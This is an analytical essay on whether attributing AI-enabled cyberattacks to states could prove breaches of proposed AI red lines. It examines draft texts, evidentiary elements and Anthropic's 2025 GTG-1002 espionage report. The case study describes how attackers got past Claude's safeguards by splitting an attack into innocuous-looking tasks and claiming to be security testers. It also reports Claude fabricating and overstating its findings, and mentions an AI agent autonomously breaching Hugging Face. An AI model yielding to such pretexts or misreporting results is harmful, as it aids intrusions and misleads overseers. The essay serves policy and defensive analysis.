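# Attributing AI-enabled cyber and influence operations to states as evidence of red-line breaches

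## What a red line, an attribution and a verification are

Attribution is a reasoned judgement about who carried out a cyberattack or propaganda operation and on whose behalf. Since 2024, companies that build AI models have published such judgements about people using their own products. They close accounts that misuse a model and sometimes name the state they believe the users worked for. Over roughly the same period, scientists, former ministers and others have pressed governments to agree on red lines for AI, meaning things that AI systems may never do or be used to do. If rival states agreed on such limits, someone would have to check that they kept to them. Attribution is one of the few ways to check without the suspect's cooperation, so it matters how much an attribution can prove.

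### Limits on use and limits on behavior

A behavioral red line is an agreed limit on what AI systems may do or be used to do. Other proposals limit inputs, such as the chips a country may buy or the size of the models it may train. Inspectors can in principle count chips, which sit in buildings and draw power. Conduct is harder to check because it leaves traces only where it happens, often on the computers of a victim who has not noticed yet.

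Behavioral red lines can limit how people use an AI system or what the system itself does. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by Stuart Russell of Berkeley and eight other contributors, explains the difference. The EU's AI Act limits use when it restricts how people may use AI-based video surveillance. A limit on behavior applies no matter who is asking, so an AI agent must not spy through a webcam even if that would help it finish a legitimate job. Russell and the other contributors expect governments to enforce limits on use mostly after the fact, through penalties, and limits on behavior partly in advance, through design requirements. An essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, puts more emphasis on checks in advance. It would have developers demonstrate before release that a system stays within the line even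 when a user tries to make it cross, but concedes that developers of current language models probably cannot do this.

An operation ordered by a state is primarily a matter of how the system was used, because officials chose to point it at a target. A limit on a system's behavior can be breached without any order. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent broke into the software platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, apparently without aiming at specific targets. In such a case, investigators need to establish whether the developer built and contained the system properly, and searching for a government behind it would probably be a waste of time.

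Red lines are hard to sort neatly into uses and behaviors. *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA* (Global Call for AI Red Lines; French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, 2025) counts the impersonation of humans as a use, while Russell's group counts it as a behavior. A single intrusion could cross both kinds of line, and a treaty would have to specify who is responsible for each breach.

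### What states have agreed so far

The Global Call asked governments to reach a political agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. As of early December, no binding international agreement on AI red lines appears to be in force.

The nearest thing to one is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which the Council of Europe (2026) describes as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. That aim is broader and softer than a list of prohibitions. The convention is also not yet in force. It takes effect at least three months after five signatories, including three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention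 on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union, so the convention cannot take effect before February 2027. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, the states that threat reports name most often, were not among the signatories.

A UN conference on autonomous weapons in Geneva ended on November 21, 2026 with a decision to keep talking and no firm commitment, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final document. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that states will instead "elaborate" an instrument whose legal status is unsettled. The EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, but it is one bloc's law for its own territory. The 2024 understanding between the American and Chinese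 leaders that humans should control nuclear weapons is not a treaty.

States have made no agreement on these red lines, so there is no breach to prove in the legal sense. It is more useful to ask how attribution could support an agreement if they made one.

### What verification has to do between rivals

Verification means checking whether parties keep an agreement. Most proposals for AI involve something like inspection. The Global Call suggests an international technical body, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to check AI systems against the agreed lines. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that rules can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that can be verified and independently audited. Inspection can work before any harm occurs, but it requires a rival to open its laboratories. Behavioral verification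 by attribution relies on observing operations in the world, so it needs nobody's permission, but it can start only after somebody has acted.

Rivals would want verification to detect breaches in time. How much time they have depends on the act. Exposing a propaganda campaign aimed at an election, for example, is far less useful after the vote than before it. Published reports are slow by this standard. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, detected an espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and published its account in November, in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company's next large report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), came out in September 2026 and covers activity it had disrupted as far back as December 2025. Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", so some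 governments may hear sooner, but the other parties to an agreement might not.

Verification must also clear states that have kept their commitments. A state can be wrongly blamed because criminals use many of the same tools as spies, or because someone has planted evidence to make an operation look like that state's work, which is called a false flag. A government that is blamed despite keeping its word gets nothing for its restraint and may well abandon it. Attribution is worse than inspection at clearing states. An inspector can visit a declared site and report that everything is in order, but an analyst of cyberattacks who finds no operations by a given state cannot easily tell whether that state held back or hid its operations well.

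The accused state will usually deny the charge whatever the evidence, so a finding also has to convince the other parties and any country whose help a penalty would need. They will ask who produced the finding and whether they can check it. Much of the best evidence about AI misuse is in developer logs, which are a company's records of accounts, prompts, outputs and tool calls on its own service. A rival government can easily object that it cannot see these logs and that a company on the other side holds them.

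### The three claims behind a breach

An attributed operation shows a breach only when three separate claims are true of it:

- **Conduct:** an AI system did the thing that the agreement prohibits.
- **Responsibility:** a particular state was responsible.
- **Coverage:** the act falls under the text that the parties agreed.

Conduct is a question of technical fact, whereas coverage depends on how the red line is interpreted. Investigators might establish exactly what an AI agent did inside a hospital's network while diplomats still dispute whether a ban on disruptive attacks covers the covert theft of records. Any of the three claims can be true while another is false, as a few cases show.

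In November 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported what Google's analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from end to end, with no human involved. The attackers' system compared versions of widely used software before and after a security fix, worked out what the fix revealed, and then wrote and launched an attack. This is very strong support for a claim that someone breached a red line against autonomous hacking, but it doesn't establish who was responsible. As Otto explains, the attribution rests on Russian-language comments in the code, and the researchers did not name a group or a state. The comments suggest that the operators read Russian, but many people who read Russian have never worked for the Russian government.

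An attribution can be specific even when the conduct probably breaches no red line. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) linked the hacking group Forest Blizzard to Unit 26165 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Few public attributions are that specific. But the group had used language models to research satellite communication protocols and radar imaging and to get help with basic scripts, and a red line is very unlikely to forbid that kind of research.

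For the remaining combination, suppose an agreement bans AI-run attacks on targets such as power companies, and investigators find a known state group inside a power company's network. Nobody doubts which state is responsible or that the agreement covers the target. But the victim's records contain only a series of commands, which a person or a model could have issued. Investigators therefore can't prove that AI ran the attack, so they can't establish a breach.

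Conduct is often a matter of degree as well. Anthropic tracks one Russian-speaking espionage actor as GTG-20006. The actor's AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it, while the human operator stepped in mainly to adjust the workflows. A rule against attacks "by AI" might or might not cover this operation, depending on how autonomous the agents were, meaning which decisions people kept for themselves. Whatever the rule's wording, a finding of breach can be no more certain than the least certain claim it rests on.

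### Who attributes, and what each can see

AI developers have the closest view of conduct because they can read what an operator asked for and what the model did in reply. Operators are sometimes careless about what they reveal. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the accounts behind one influence operation asked ChatGPT to write and polish internal work reports that described their own security precautions. But a developer sees little beyond its own service, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and not always to one AI model. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, commenting on Anthropic's data about 832 accounts in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, adds that more sophisticated actors may deliberately choose open-source models or other providers to avoid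 monitoring. If so, the developers' sample leans toward careless and less skilled operators, which makes it less useful for verifying the conduct of a competent intelligence service.

Security companies study victims' networks, the malicious software left there, and the servers that attackers rent, and they follow the same groups for years. In early 2024 Microsoft was tracking more than 300 groups, including 160 that it classed as nation-state actors. This gives security companies a good basis for saying that a known group is behind a new attack. But they seldom have the attackers' prompts, so they must infer the part AI played from what the attack left behind. Google both develops AI models and investigates attacks. The May 2026 issue of the Google Threat Intelligence Group's threat tracker drew on investigations at breached organizations, use of Google's Gemini models, and the group's other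 research.

Intelligence agencies can intercept communications and recruit informants, so they have the best chance of learning who gave an order or paid for the work, which is the hardest part of the responsibility claim. They are also the least willing to show their evidence, because they can lose a source by publishing it. Academic and other independent researchers collect what is public, such as social media posts, website registrations, leaked documents and samples of malicious software. They can publish all of it for others to check, but they rarely see inside an operation. The parties to the agreement, or whatever tribunal they set up, have special authority over coverage, and none of these bodies do.

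### Developers' threat reports since 2024

A threat report is a published account, by an AI developer or security company, of misuse it has found. Developers' reports on state-linked groups effectively begin on February 14, 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI jointly reported on five of them. Microsoft's analysts identified the groups by observing activity on infrastructure they already associated with them. They passed the information to OpenAI, which closed the accounts and published its own summary, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024). The companies therefore had a view of who these users were before studying what they had asked, which is easier than starting from a suspicious account and trying to link it to a government.

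| Group | State link, as Microsoft described it | What the group used the models for |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russian military intelligence, GRU Unit 26165 | Research on satellites and radar; basic scripting |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korean | Finding experts on North Korea; reading about publicly known software flaws; drafting text for phishing (deceptive messages that trick people into giving access) |
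| Crimson Sandstorm | Iranian, "assessed to be connected" to the Revolutionary Guard | Phishing emails; code for apps and websites; ways to avoid detection |
| Charcoal Typhoon | Chinese state-affiliated | Research on companies and security tools; scripts; translation and likely phishing text |
| Salmon Typhoon | Chinese state-affiliated | Translating technical papers; questions about intelligence agencies and prominent people; fixing code |

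Both companies judged the effect to be small. Microsoft had seen no significant attacks that used the models it monitored, and said the groups treated AI as another productivity tool. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cyber work beyond what non-AI tools already allowed. When Salmon Typhoon asked for code with a possible malicious purpose, the model declined. Both companies sell AI products, so they had reason to find the dangers modest, and they could report only the use they had noticed. Still, the listed uses are consistent with their judgment, since many are things an office worker might do with a chatbot.

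OpenAI, Google and Anthropic followed with regular reports. In November 2025 the Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) reported that attackers had begun to deploy malware that uses AI to change its own behavior while it runs. By September 2026 AI was directly executing or orchestrating most of the cyber operations in Anthropic's report, while people set the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen. Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had found, so the proportion does not describe misuse in general.

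The change affects responsibility as well as conduct. A campaign against many victims at once used to require a staff of skilled specialists, so it suggested a state or something close to one. Anthropic's 2026 report includes one such campaign run by a state espionage operator and another run by a hacktivist with stolen access keys.

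## Writing a red line that an incident can breach

Governments have not yet agreed on wording that would make any of these operations a breach. The wording so far comes from scientists and campaigners, who wrote it to win broad support and mostly for checks that developers would make before releasing a model. Much of it is therefore hard to apply to an attack that has already happened.

### The proposed texts

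The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together Chinese and Western scientists, who proposed five red lines for AI in Beijing in March 2024. The cyberattack line in their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any AI system able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm." An attack could provide evidence for much of this, since investigators can examine how the AI behaved and accountants can add up the losses. But the line is about an ability, and it doesn't specify who is responsible for a system that has it. The signatories wanted developers to show in advance, through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems would not cross the lines, an approach in which the question of blame for an attack hardly arises.

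Later IDAIS statements appear to have added to the Beijing line without replacing it. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the Venice statement published in Noema in September 2024, called on developers to demonstrate compliance to their domestic authorities, whom a rival government would then have to trust. The Shanghai statement of July 2025 called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Such lines would suit attribution better, because outsiders can observe an action more easily than an ability.

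The London statement of April 2026 deals with cyberattacks at length but proposes no red line. Its full text is in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories worry mainly about non-state actors, who they expect to gain some state-level attack capabilities within a year of the statement. They want governments and developers to set thresholds of cyber capability that trigger testing and delayed release, and to give those thresholds legal force. The thresholds govern what developers do before release, so a state that misused a model afterwards would not breach them.

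The cyber example in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is a ban on "the uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure." When the campaign began in September 2025 that was the whole example. The organizers have since added three minimum cases, and each would be difficult to prove from an incident:

- Mass campaigns that trick people out of their passwords count if AI puts them within a novice's reach. An attack by a skilled intelligence service cannot show what a novice could have done.
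- Attacks in which AI handles every stage count if the target is "hardened" critical infrastructure. An accused government could reply that a target which fell so easily was never hardened.
- The discovery and exploitation of unknown software flaws counts if it "systematically outpaces" the defenders' repairs. That is a trend across many flaws, which no single incident can establish.

In fairness, the organizers do not endorse any specific line, and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

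Their example on impersonation is much easier to breach. It would ban AI systems that deceive users into believing they are dealing with a human. The ban has no threshold of harm or scale, so a single undisclosed chatbot would breach it, whether it is a shop's customer service bot or a fake citizen run by a foreign intelligence service. The ban might not cover a fake account that publishes articles but never talks to anyone.

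Governments produced no substitute in 2026. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Two months later, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). In late November, Udinmwen reported that the two presidents wanted humans involved in major military decisions made by AI, and that neither side had explained how this would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). It is unclear whether a covert intrusion would count as a major military decision. That month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking member states to develop a framework for AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework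 to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

### The elements of a cyber red line

Suppose governments turned these ideas into a rule like this one, which is only an illustration:

*A party must not use an AI system to attack critical infrastructure in another party's territory, where the system carries out the attack without human approval and the attack intentionally interrupts a service to the public.*

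The rule has six elements, and a finding of breach needs evidence for all of them.

| Element | What the accuser must show | Evidence that could show it | Who usually holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the rule binds | The operators acted for a party to the agreement | Links to a known group; orders; payments; intercepted messages | Security companies; intelligence agencies |
| What the AI did | An AI system issued the commands that made up the attack | Prompts, outputs and tool calls; AI software left on the victim's machines | The AI developer; the victim and its investigators |
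| Autonomy | No person approved the decisive steps | The timing and content of human messages; the settings of the attackers' software | The AI developer; the attackers |
| Target | The machines served critical infrastructure in another party's territory | Records of who owns the machines and what they do | The victim; its national regulator |
| Harm | The attack interrupted a public service | Outage and repair records | The victim; its national regulator |
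| Intent | The attackers wanted the interruption | Orders; prompts; the design of the malicious code | The attackers; intelligence agencies; sometimes the AI developer |

A victim can largely prove on its own what was targeted and what harm resulted. It will often need the developer's logs to prove what the AI did and how autonomously it acted. If the attackers used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer being able to monitor it, the attackers may hold the only complete record of what the AI did.

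Autonomy is probably the easiest element to evade. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports that experts at a December 2025 meeting in London worried about "rubber-stamping" in military AI that requires human approval. It is hard to verify whether a person reviewed a machine's decision or merely clicked to accept it. A state could exploit this by paying a clerk to approve every step of an attack. Drafters can reduce the problem by specifying which decisions a human must make, such as choosing the target and ordering the shutdown. They should also avoid limiting the red line to wholly automated attacks. BISI's *Anthropic AI cyberattacks* reports that AI did most of the work in the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude, so a red line with that limit would not have covered it.

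The harm element creates a different problem. If a breach requires an interrupted service, an attack that defenders stop in time is not a breach, even though the attacker did the same thing as in a successful attack. Applying the Beijing line to incidents would raise the same problem, and would also require a figure for "serious" losses and a date by which to count them.

Drafters could leave intent out of the red line. An accuser would then need less evidence from inside the attacker's government. A state would also be responsible for an agent that escaped its control, like the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face. Some governments would object to being held in breach for an accident. But an accidental hospital shutdown does as much damage as a deliberate one, and a strict rule would give states a reason to contain their agents properly.

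### Capability lines and use lines

The illustrative rule is a use line, which a state breaches by using an AI system in a prohibited way. The Beijing line is a capability line that limits what a system "should be able to" do, so a developer can cross it even if nobody carries out an attack.

When an AI system carries out an attack autonomously, the attack proves that the system had the capability. If the red line prohibits building a system with that capability, the breach happened earlier, when someone built the system. The state at fault may then be the one whose company developed the model, not the one that used it in the attack. Investigators would have to identify the model, but who used it would hardly matter. A laboratory test could establish the same breach and do less damage.

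Read literally, the Beijing line may already have been breached. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The timeline is months not years* describes Anthropic's Mythos model as able to find and exploit software flaws from start to finish with no human involvement. A system that can do this can probably also cause serious losses, though the two are not quite the same. If the line became law as written, the United States might well be in breach on the first day, judging by public descriptions of an American product. It is therefore hard to imagine governments accepting the line without changes. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* similarly expects UN efforts in general to have limited impact while the main AI cyber powers are unwilling to accept meaningful limits on their capabilities.

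It may also be unclear whose capability an attack demonstrates. The attackers may have trained an open-weight model further, or built an agentic framework around it, which is software that lets the model plan and carry out a chain of actions with tools. Without these additions, the model might not have been capable of the attack. If "AI system" includes everything the attackers added, their own state may have built the system that breached the red line.

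Capability lines can work before anyone suffers harm, whereas a use line doesn't address a dangerous system until someone misuses it. But checking compliance with a capability line requires testing systems. A lack of attacks is poor evidence of compliance, because a developer could have a very capable system that nobody has yet used in an attack.

### An attack with the victim's own model

Suppose a group in state A uses an AI agent built on a model from a company in state B. The agent shuts down a water utility in B for two days, and no person approved the shutdown. Assume for now that the group takes orders from A's military and that everyone accepts these facts.

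Under the illustrative use line, A is in breach if the group's conduct legally counts as A's own, even though B's company supplied the model. Under the Beijing wording, B is in breach because its company built a model that could do this, unless that capability came from the group's additions. Although A injured B, A is not in breach, because the wording does not prohibit using such a system. A could file a complaint against B and use B's incident report as evidence.

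Under the wording of the Global Call, the answer depends on how the group obtained the model. If the group opened ordinary customer accounts, B can argue that the release was controlled because its company monitors customers and closes accounts. That argument is much weaker for an open-weight model, since the company cannot recall downloaded copies. If A's spies stole the model, B can say that its company never released it.

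These differences also affect what evidence is available. B's company holds the logs that would prove the agent acted autonomously. Under a use line, B has good reason to publish them, but under a capability line they would show that B was in breach. B would then probably withhold them, and other countries would lose the best evidence against A. An agreement that contains both kinds of line should therefore protect a party that promptly reports misuse of its own companies' models. A simpler solution would be to check capabilities through testing and count incidents only against whoever used the system.

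If the group were criminals with no link to A's government, nobody would be in breach of a use line that covers only a state's own operations. This case is more likely if the London signatories' forecast about non-state actors is right. Drafters could add a duty to act against such groups, modeled on a voluntary 2015 UN norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. B would then have to prove that A knew and did nothing. B could create part of that evidence by sending A a detailed warning and recording what happens next.

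### Why espionage is a difficult case

If the agent had only copied the water utility's engineering plans, most of the argument against A would fail. States routinely spy on one another, and international law has no general ban on it. National laws make spying a crime, and a particular method may violate another international rule, such as the one protecting embassies. Lawyers disagree about whether breaking into a computer in another country violates that country's sovereignty. But a government accused only of stealing secrets can plausibly claim that it broke no international rule, and the accuser's own agencies probably steal secrets too. The United States and China agreed in 2015 to limit the theft of commercial secrets, but that pledge did not cover ordinary spying on governments and armies.

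International norms are firmer about damage. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts, including members from the United States, Russia and China, agreed on voluntary norms for conduct in cyberspace. Under one of them, states should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that breaks their international obligations and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public. The General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the group's report. The norm does not cover an intruder who reads a utility's files without causing damage or disrupting service.

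An investigator may not be able to tell espionage from preparation for sabotage in time. An intruder in a water utility's network might be copying plans or preparing to cut off the supply, and the early traces look much alike because both require mapping the network and keeping access to it. If the agreed line covers only disruption, a state caught at this stage could in principle defend itself by admitting to espionage. The clearest proof that it intended disruption would come when the water supply was cut off.

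### A narrow line or a broad one

Drafters could ban all autonomous intrusion, whatever its purpose. The World Economic Forum contributors list a similar line, "No breaking into computer systems," among their examples, but do not recommend that governments adopt it. A narrower line would ban only autonomous attacks that disrupt critical infrastructure.

The broad line is clearer because a breach depends on whether the owner authorized the access, which the owner knows except in a few disputes about security testing. The narrow line needs definitions of "disrupt" and "critical infrastructure." The London statement's examples of what attackers might shut down are a reasonable start: hospitals, water supply, the electrical grid, financial markets and air traffic control. For the rest, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* suggests that drafters first describe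 conduct that is definitely acceptable and conduct that is definitely not, then use case studies to narrow the gray area between them. For a cyber line, they could attach a list of worked cases to the agreement.

The broad line also covers activity such as espionage, preparation for sabotage and failed attacks. The narrow line would miss most of what threat reports describe. According to a Royal United Services Institute paper, *Rethinking cyber deterrence in a multipolar world*, there has been no "catastrophic nationwide cyber attack," but Russia and China in particular have kept up low-level activity against Western infrastructure. A narrow line might go years without a reported breach, and it would be hard to know whether the agreement was a reason for that.

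But the broad line would produce constant accusations. The security company IOActive (2026) reported the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the centre had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026, and that it believed around 75% were linked to hostile states. That is roughly 150 incidents, or about three a week, in one country. The figures cover attacks of every kind, and many probably involved no autonomous AI, but a growing share would fall under the broad line as AI agents take over more of the routine work of hacking. Each party would soon be accusing the others of things its own agencies do, and a serious accusation would be easy to overlook. The line would also fail one of the World Economic Forum contributors' own tests, that a violation be obviously unacceptable, because governments evidently accept espionage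 when they conduct it themselves.

The narrow line is the better choice for an agreement that relies on attribution, because breaches would be rare and conspicuous and victims could prove much of the case themselves. Drafters could extend it a little by banning autonomous intrusion into the control systems that physically run listed facilities, but not into their office networks, even if the intruder does no harm. The accuser would then not need to prove harm or intent, and the ban would also cover preparations for sabotage. Intelligence agencies would have to give up some access, but they could still spy in most other places.

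Both the narrow and the broad line still require proof that AI acted autonomously, which may not be worth the trouble. The 2015 norm applies to the disruption of a water supply whether a person or a machine issues the commands. An AI red line on the same act requires the victim to prove more, even though the harm is no worse. The best arguments for keeping the requirement are that an autonomous agent can spread an attack further than anyone intended, and that governments might accept a binding rule about AI but refuse one about cyberattacks in general. If they would accept the general rule, it would be better to make any deliberate disruption a breach and treat the use of an autonomous system as grounds for a heavier penalty, because a victim could then prove the breach without the developer's logs.

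## Reading a developer's evidence: the 2025 Claude espionage campaign

If a red line depends on autonomy, an accuser will usually want the developer's logs. The best-known public case built on such logs is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's report describes the logs but does not reproduce them, so outsiders have to judge the evidence from the company's account.

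### How the campaign worked

In mid-September 2025, one of Anthropic's automated monitoring systems flagged suspicious use of Claude. Over the next ten days, staff investigated, banned accounts as they found them, warned affected organizations and worked with authorities. The group had targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them.

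The attackers built an agentic framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and connected it to security-testing tools, most of them open source. After a person entered a target, the framework split the attack into small tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude, so that each task looked like routine technical work. The attackers also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms testing their clients' defenses. Claude surveyed the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen credentials on other machines and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value.

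Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and had to approve three later steps: moving from surveying a system to exploiting it, using stolen credentials to go further into a network, and taking data from the victim. In a shorter blog post, the company estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

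Anthropic staff released more details in June 2026 in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). They reported that the victims included critical infrastructure as well as governments. The AI had collected and compressed tens of thousands of internal records for removal, and a person directed the final download.

### What the logs can show

A developer's logs are most useful as evidence of conduct, and GTG-1002 shows how much they can add to a victim's record of commands. Guru and colleagues counted 30 techniques in its activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of hacking techniques. Dozens of actors they rated medium risk had similar profiles, and a few low-risk actors used even more techniques. They gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score because of how its AI linked the steps together, which the catalog has no entry for. Someone with only the list of techniques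 would probably have taken this for an ordinary intrusion.

Anthropic relies most on evidence from timing. At the peak, Claude received thousands of requests, often several per second, and the report treats this rate as proof that the AI was working autonomously. The blog post first gave the rate as thousands of requests per second, which was too high by a factor of perhaps a thousand. Anthropic corrected it the next day, and the full report uses the lower rate.

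The lower rate still supports Anthropic's conclusion but doesn't prove it on its own. If Claude was receiving three requests per second while the group worked on 30 targets at once, each target averaged one request every ten seconds, which is too fast for one operator but not for a large team. To rule out a large team, an investigator would need the rate within single sessions, which Anthropic could calculate but did not publish. A fast stream of requests also doesn't show that the model decided what to do next, because the attackers' own software managed the transitions between phases. The long stretches in which Claude worked without any human message are better evidence, and the report gives two examples, discussed below.

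The logs also record the operators' pretexts, including the claim that they were testing a client's defenses. An honest tester would type the same thing, so the claim alone proves little about intent. Only a network's owner can confirm whether it hired a tester. Anthropic contacted the affected organizations, but its report includes no statement from any of them.

Claude's own reports of success are weak evidence. The model often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. An investigator who counted successful intrusions from Claude's summaries would count too many. Responses from the target's systems are more reliable, and confirmation from the victim is better still. Anthropic says it validated a handful of intrusions but doesn't explain how. It also used Claude extensively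 to analyze the data from the investigation, and the report doesn't describe how staff checked that analysis for exaggeration or fabrication.

### What the logs leave out

If the operators used other models to write the framework or read the stolen documents, Anthropic would have no record of it. The report mentions evidence that the group passed its access to other teams after the first intrusions. Anthropic could not see whether those teams did more spying or something worse.

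Logs also reveal little about the harm to the victim. They can show that Claude copied a table of user accounts, but not whether the owner had to shut systems down, what the repairs cost, or whether the attackers ever used the data.

Finally, a log shows which account was used, but not who was using it. GTG-1002 used many accounts, with separate instances of Claude doing parts of the work on different targets, and connected through a network designed to hide the traffic's origin. Anthropic had to infer that one group controlled all the accounts. The inference may well be sound, since the accounts apparently shared a framework and a hidden network, but Anthropic's report doesn't set out the links. If investigators mistook two groups for one, the number of targets and the apparent scale of the operation would be too high.

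### What "80 to 90 percent" measures

The figure depends on what one counts, and Anthropic has described it in several ways. The full report applies it to "tactical work" and puts the human share at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort," while the blog post applies it to the whole campaign. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, gave Congress two more versions in December 2025, both printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). His written testimony gives it as the share of the campaign's tasks, and his spoken statement as the share of work that people previously had to do.

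The report says the estimate comes from an analysis of tempo, request volumes and patterns of activity, but gives no formula. It includes two worked examples with times for Claude and the human operator. These examples and Graham's comparison of Claude to a ten-person team managed by one operator allow some rough calculations.

| What is counted | AI's share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on a break-in | 86 to 99 percent | Claude, 1 to 4 hours; operator, 2 to 10 minutes |
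| Time spent on stealing from a database | 86 to 99 percent | Claude, 2 to 6 hours; operator, 5 to 20 minutes |
| Steps listed in the two examples | 83 and 90 percent | 5 of 6 steps and 9 of 10, with the operator's review and approval as one step |
| Labor | About 91 percent | The work of ten people, plus one manager |
| Approvals to exploit, to use credentials and to remove data | None | People made all of these decisions |

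The lowest time shares combine Claude's shortest time with the operator's longest, and the highest do the reverse. Counting steps gives the share closest to Anthropic's figure, though this may be a coincidence. Such a count is also arbitrary, because splitting the single step "discovery" into scanning, listing services and mapping would raise the AI's share without any change in what happened.

All but the last row probably overstate the AI's share of the work, because the logs miss much of what the humans did. If an operator spent an hour checking a stolen password by hand, or arguing with a colleague about the next target, the logs would not show it. There was probably a lot of this work, since Graham told the committee that Claude's fabrications forced the operators to validate its claims carefully. The figures also seem to leave out the work of building the framework. In CyberScoop's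 *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest part of the system and said that it was labor-intensive for humans. Whether to count it depends on the red line. A rule about how an attack is carried out could reasonably leave out the preparation, just as the time spent designing a missile is little evidence of who guides it in flight.

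The figure is also in some tension with another of Anthropic's findings. Klein said the group mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off, and Graham added that it took lunch breaks. If Claude could work alone for up to six hours, we would expect some activity to continue into the evening. Perhaps Klein and Graham meant only the operators' own messages. But if Claude's activity stopped too, the campaign depended more on people being present than the percentage implies.

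For a red line, what humans decided matters more than how much of the work they did. A person who spends two minutes approving a break-in does almost none of the work but still decides whether it happens. In Anthropic's example, operators spent two to ten minutes reviewing up to four hours of work by Claude, which could mean a careful reading of a short summary or a glance before a click. It would help to know how often they rejected or changed what Claude proposed, since that would show whether they were in command or approving almost as a formality. Logs should contain this information. An accuser that had to prove autonomy would do better to publish a list of decisions for each victim than a single percentage. The list would show who made each decision, how long it took and how often a person overruled the model.

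### The critics and Anthropic's replies

Security researchers soon complained that outsiders could not check the report. It contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that let others recognize the same attacker. According to CyberScoop, the British researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that the report gave defenders nothing to act on. A consultant quoted by The Stack called it "90% Flex 10% Value," and another researcher, quoted in the AI Incident Database, called it "marketing guff."

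Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), made a more useful criticism. She credited Anthropic with disclosing the campaign, but pointed out that readers still didn't know which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had to step in or how reliable the output was. She wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures.

Beaumont and Easterly asked for different evidence. Indicators would help to establish who was responsible, because a security company could compare the attackers' servers with those of groups it already follows. They would be almost no help in assessing autonomy. Prompts and timestamps would help with autonomy, but probably not with naming a state. File fingerprints would have been of limited use because the group relied mostly on public tools. The addresses of its hidden network would have been more useful.

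Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had agreements, but did not want to publish them. Graham testified that the recipients included rival AI developers. There are sensible reasons for this caution. Attackers abandon servers once they see them on a list, and a detailed account of the evidence can teach them how to avoid detection. The private sharing also gives some assurance that the campaign took place, because competitors, authorities and the supposed victims could inspect the evidence and might expose an invented campaign. It gives no assurance to a government outside that group. Anthropic has since changed its practice and included indicators of compromise in its September 2026 report, which suggests that it could have released at least some in 2025.

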